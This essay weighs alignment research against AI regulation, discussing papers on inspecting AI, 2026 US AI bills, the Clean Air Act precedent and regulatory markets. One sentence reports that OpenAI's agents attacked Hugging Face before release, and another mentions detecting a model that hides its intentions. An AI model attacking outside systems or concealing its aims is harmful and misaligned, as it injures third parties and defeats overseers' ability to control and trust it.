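AISafety.info's *What technical research would be helpful for governance?* lists mostly technical governance work, such as finding illegal data centres and designing cryptography that would let inspectors monitor a company without learning its trade secrets. It also includes developing types of AI that are easier to align, which is alignment research. A funder could accept that regulation needs technical work but fund only data-centre detection, which would not advance alignment. The two kinds of work overlap most in evaluation, where a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding its intentions would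 help both inspectors and developers.

Even ordinary AI systems are hard to inspect. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) took two checklists for governments buying AI, one from Canada and one from the World Economic Forum, and asked which of the technical requirements experts could verify. Experts could check whether the people who labelled the training data agreed with one another, and could set up an alarm for when a system's outputs left a set range. But they could not say what a given level of labellers' disagreement over traffic images would mean for the safety of a self-driving car.

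Other requirements needed knowledge from outside computer science. For example, some healthcare algorithms predicted patients' costs without bias, but using cost as a proxy for illness could understate the needs of minority patients, who spent less because they had less access to care. Shen and colleagues assumed that governments had all the qualified experts they needed, so the gap in practice is wider than the one they describe.

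The Stanford-led paper *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) analyzes four popular proposals for regulating AI and includes the shortage of experts among their difficulties. Disclosure rules may demand information that nobody can collect, and agencies need expertise to verify what they receive. Registration criteria may not track risk. Licensing needs standards that work however customers use a model, and such standards are difficult to define. Auditing is expensive and needs uniform criteria and auditors who stay independent of the companies they inspect.

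Guha and colleagues also argue that rules about AI are sometimes the wrong tool. To prevent biological attacks, for example, governments might do better to control laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials. The objector has a point here, because such controls need neither alignment research nor AI inspectors. They help against people who misuse AI, but they would do less about a system that pursues harmful aims by itself and could find other routes. Guha and colleagues were also judging chatbots from 2023 when they expressed scepticism about AI's part in biological attacks, and models have become far more capable since.

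### What governments have done so far

The objection also depends on governments acting, and most have avoided binding rules for the companies that build models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI could act on their findings. Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until harm occurs.

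The survey leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. In September 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. By December the proposals were stronger. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

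- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify models.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, but requires a licence before a company can release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much a developer puts into building a model.

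The SAFE AI Act combines a test with something close to a size limit. But it leaves the hardest technical questions to government officials, who would have to write the safety standards and decide when a model was too dangerous to release. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage.

### Rules that bring about the technology they need

An objector can answer that regulation can come before the technology needed to comply with it. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. The industry said it could not do this in time. A company that missed the standard faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most new cars cost.

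In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency gave carmakers another year and set weaker temporary limits. These limits still led manufacturers to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to most 1975 models. Congress postponed the full standards again, but the law succeeded five or six years late, when the standards took effect for hydrocarbons in 1980 and for carbon monoxide in 1981.

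Inspectors could measure exhaust gases from the start, so everyone knew what counted as success. Engineers had also built catalytic converters in the 1950s, so the industry mainly had to make them cheap and durable and switch to unleaded petrol. Alignment has no agreed measure of success and no method shown to work on systems more capable than people. The delay also caused damage that society could survive, several more years of higher pollution from cars, whereas a single dangerous AI system released during an extension might do irreversible harm.

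Carmakers needed research to comply with the Clean Air Act, and they and their suppliers had to pay for it. A strict AI rule could likewise make AI companies pay for the methods they need to comply, and charities would then have less reason to fund those methods. But someone would still have to develop the test that companies must pass. A company has little reason to pay for a strict test of its own product, so public or charitable money would matter most for this work.

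If the technology were not ready by the deadline, the government could extend the deadline, as it did for cars, or block new systems until the technology was ready. Blocking new systems would protect the public only if the rule also covered systems that companies were training or using internally, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release. The pressure for an extension would grow with the money at stake.

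Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want to use competition to improve inspection. In their proposal for regulatory markets, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer must hire one. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes. The independent verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would have a similar role.

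This could work well for common harms, because the government could compare the records of different regulators. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the target is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, but a lax regulator allows 1%. Its clients would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, compared with about 99% for the clients of a regulator that met the target. Since developers choose whom to hire, the lax regulator might also win more business. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead of their records, which would take the same research that the market was supposed to supply.

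### Putting regulation or a halt first

Some people think regulation matters more than alignment research because a safe method is no use if careless developers ignore it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers find a reliable method in time, and a separate 20% chance that every developer would then use it. The chance of both is 10%. Guaranteeing the discovery would raise that to 20%, while a law that made it 80% likely that every developer would use the method would raise it to 40%. On these numbers, the next dollar should go to regulation. But if researchers had no chance of finding a method, a law about using it would not help. Research and regulation are therefore complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful, but this does not imply that they need equal funding.

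Others would rather stop the development of more powerful AI than regulate it. Stanciuc reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. A halt may be easier to enforce than detailed regulation, because inspectors could look for large training runs without assessing a system's goals. But they would need a measurable definition of superintelligence, and other countries would have to join. A permanent worldwide halt comes closest to making alignment research unnecessary, because it would remove much of the need to align systems more capable than people. A temporary halt would depend on that research, since its main benefit would be the extra time to do it.

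Relying on governments also assumes that they want to restrain AI. Leigh's argument that preventing a catastrophe wins few votes applies here too, and Schwab and colleagues note that many governments are more concerned with getting a fair share of AI's benefits. Hadfield notes that governments also hear conflicting advice, because leading AI scientists disagree about whether the danger is real.

Companies can use the need for research to delay regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use evaluations and alignment techniques to steer governments towards voluntary standards. In 2024, for example, Amodei argued that the science of evaluation was so new that California should not "legislate too prescriptively, too early". The paper does not claim that the techniques fail to protect people. Replying to the objection by saying that regulation needs technical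 solutions can also help companies delay it, because a company can agree and ask lawmakers to wait for those solutions. Lawmakers can answer that safety plans and registration need hardly any technical solutions.

A related view is that alignment funding matters most when policy is stalled, because safety then depends on what companies do voluntarily. This is a good argument for finding methods cheap enough that companies will adopt them unprompted. It is a weaker argument for developing expensive methods, which companies may not use until a law requires them. But those methods, and the tests needed to enforce such a law, could take years to develop. If work on them starts only after the law passes, an 18-month delay may not be long enough to finish them.
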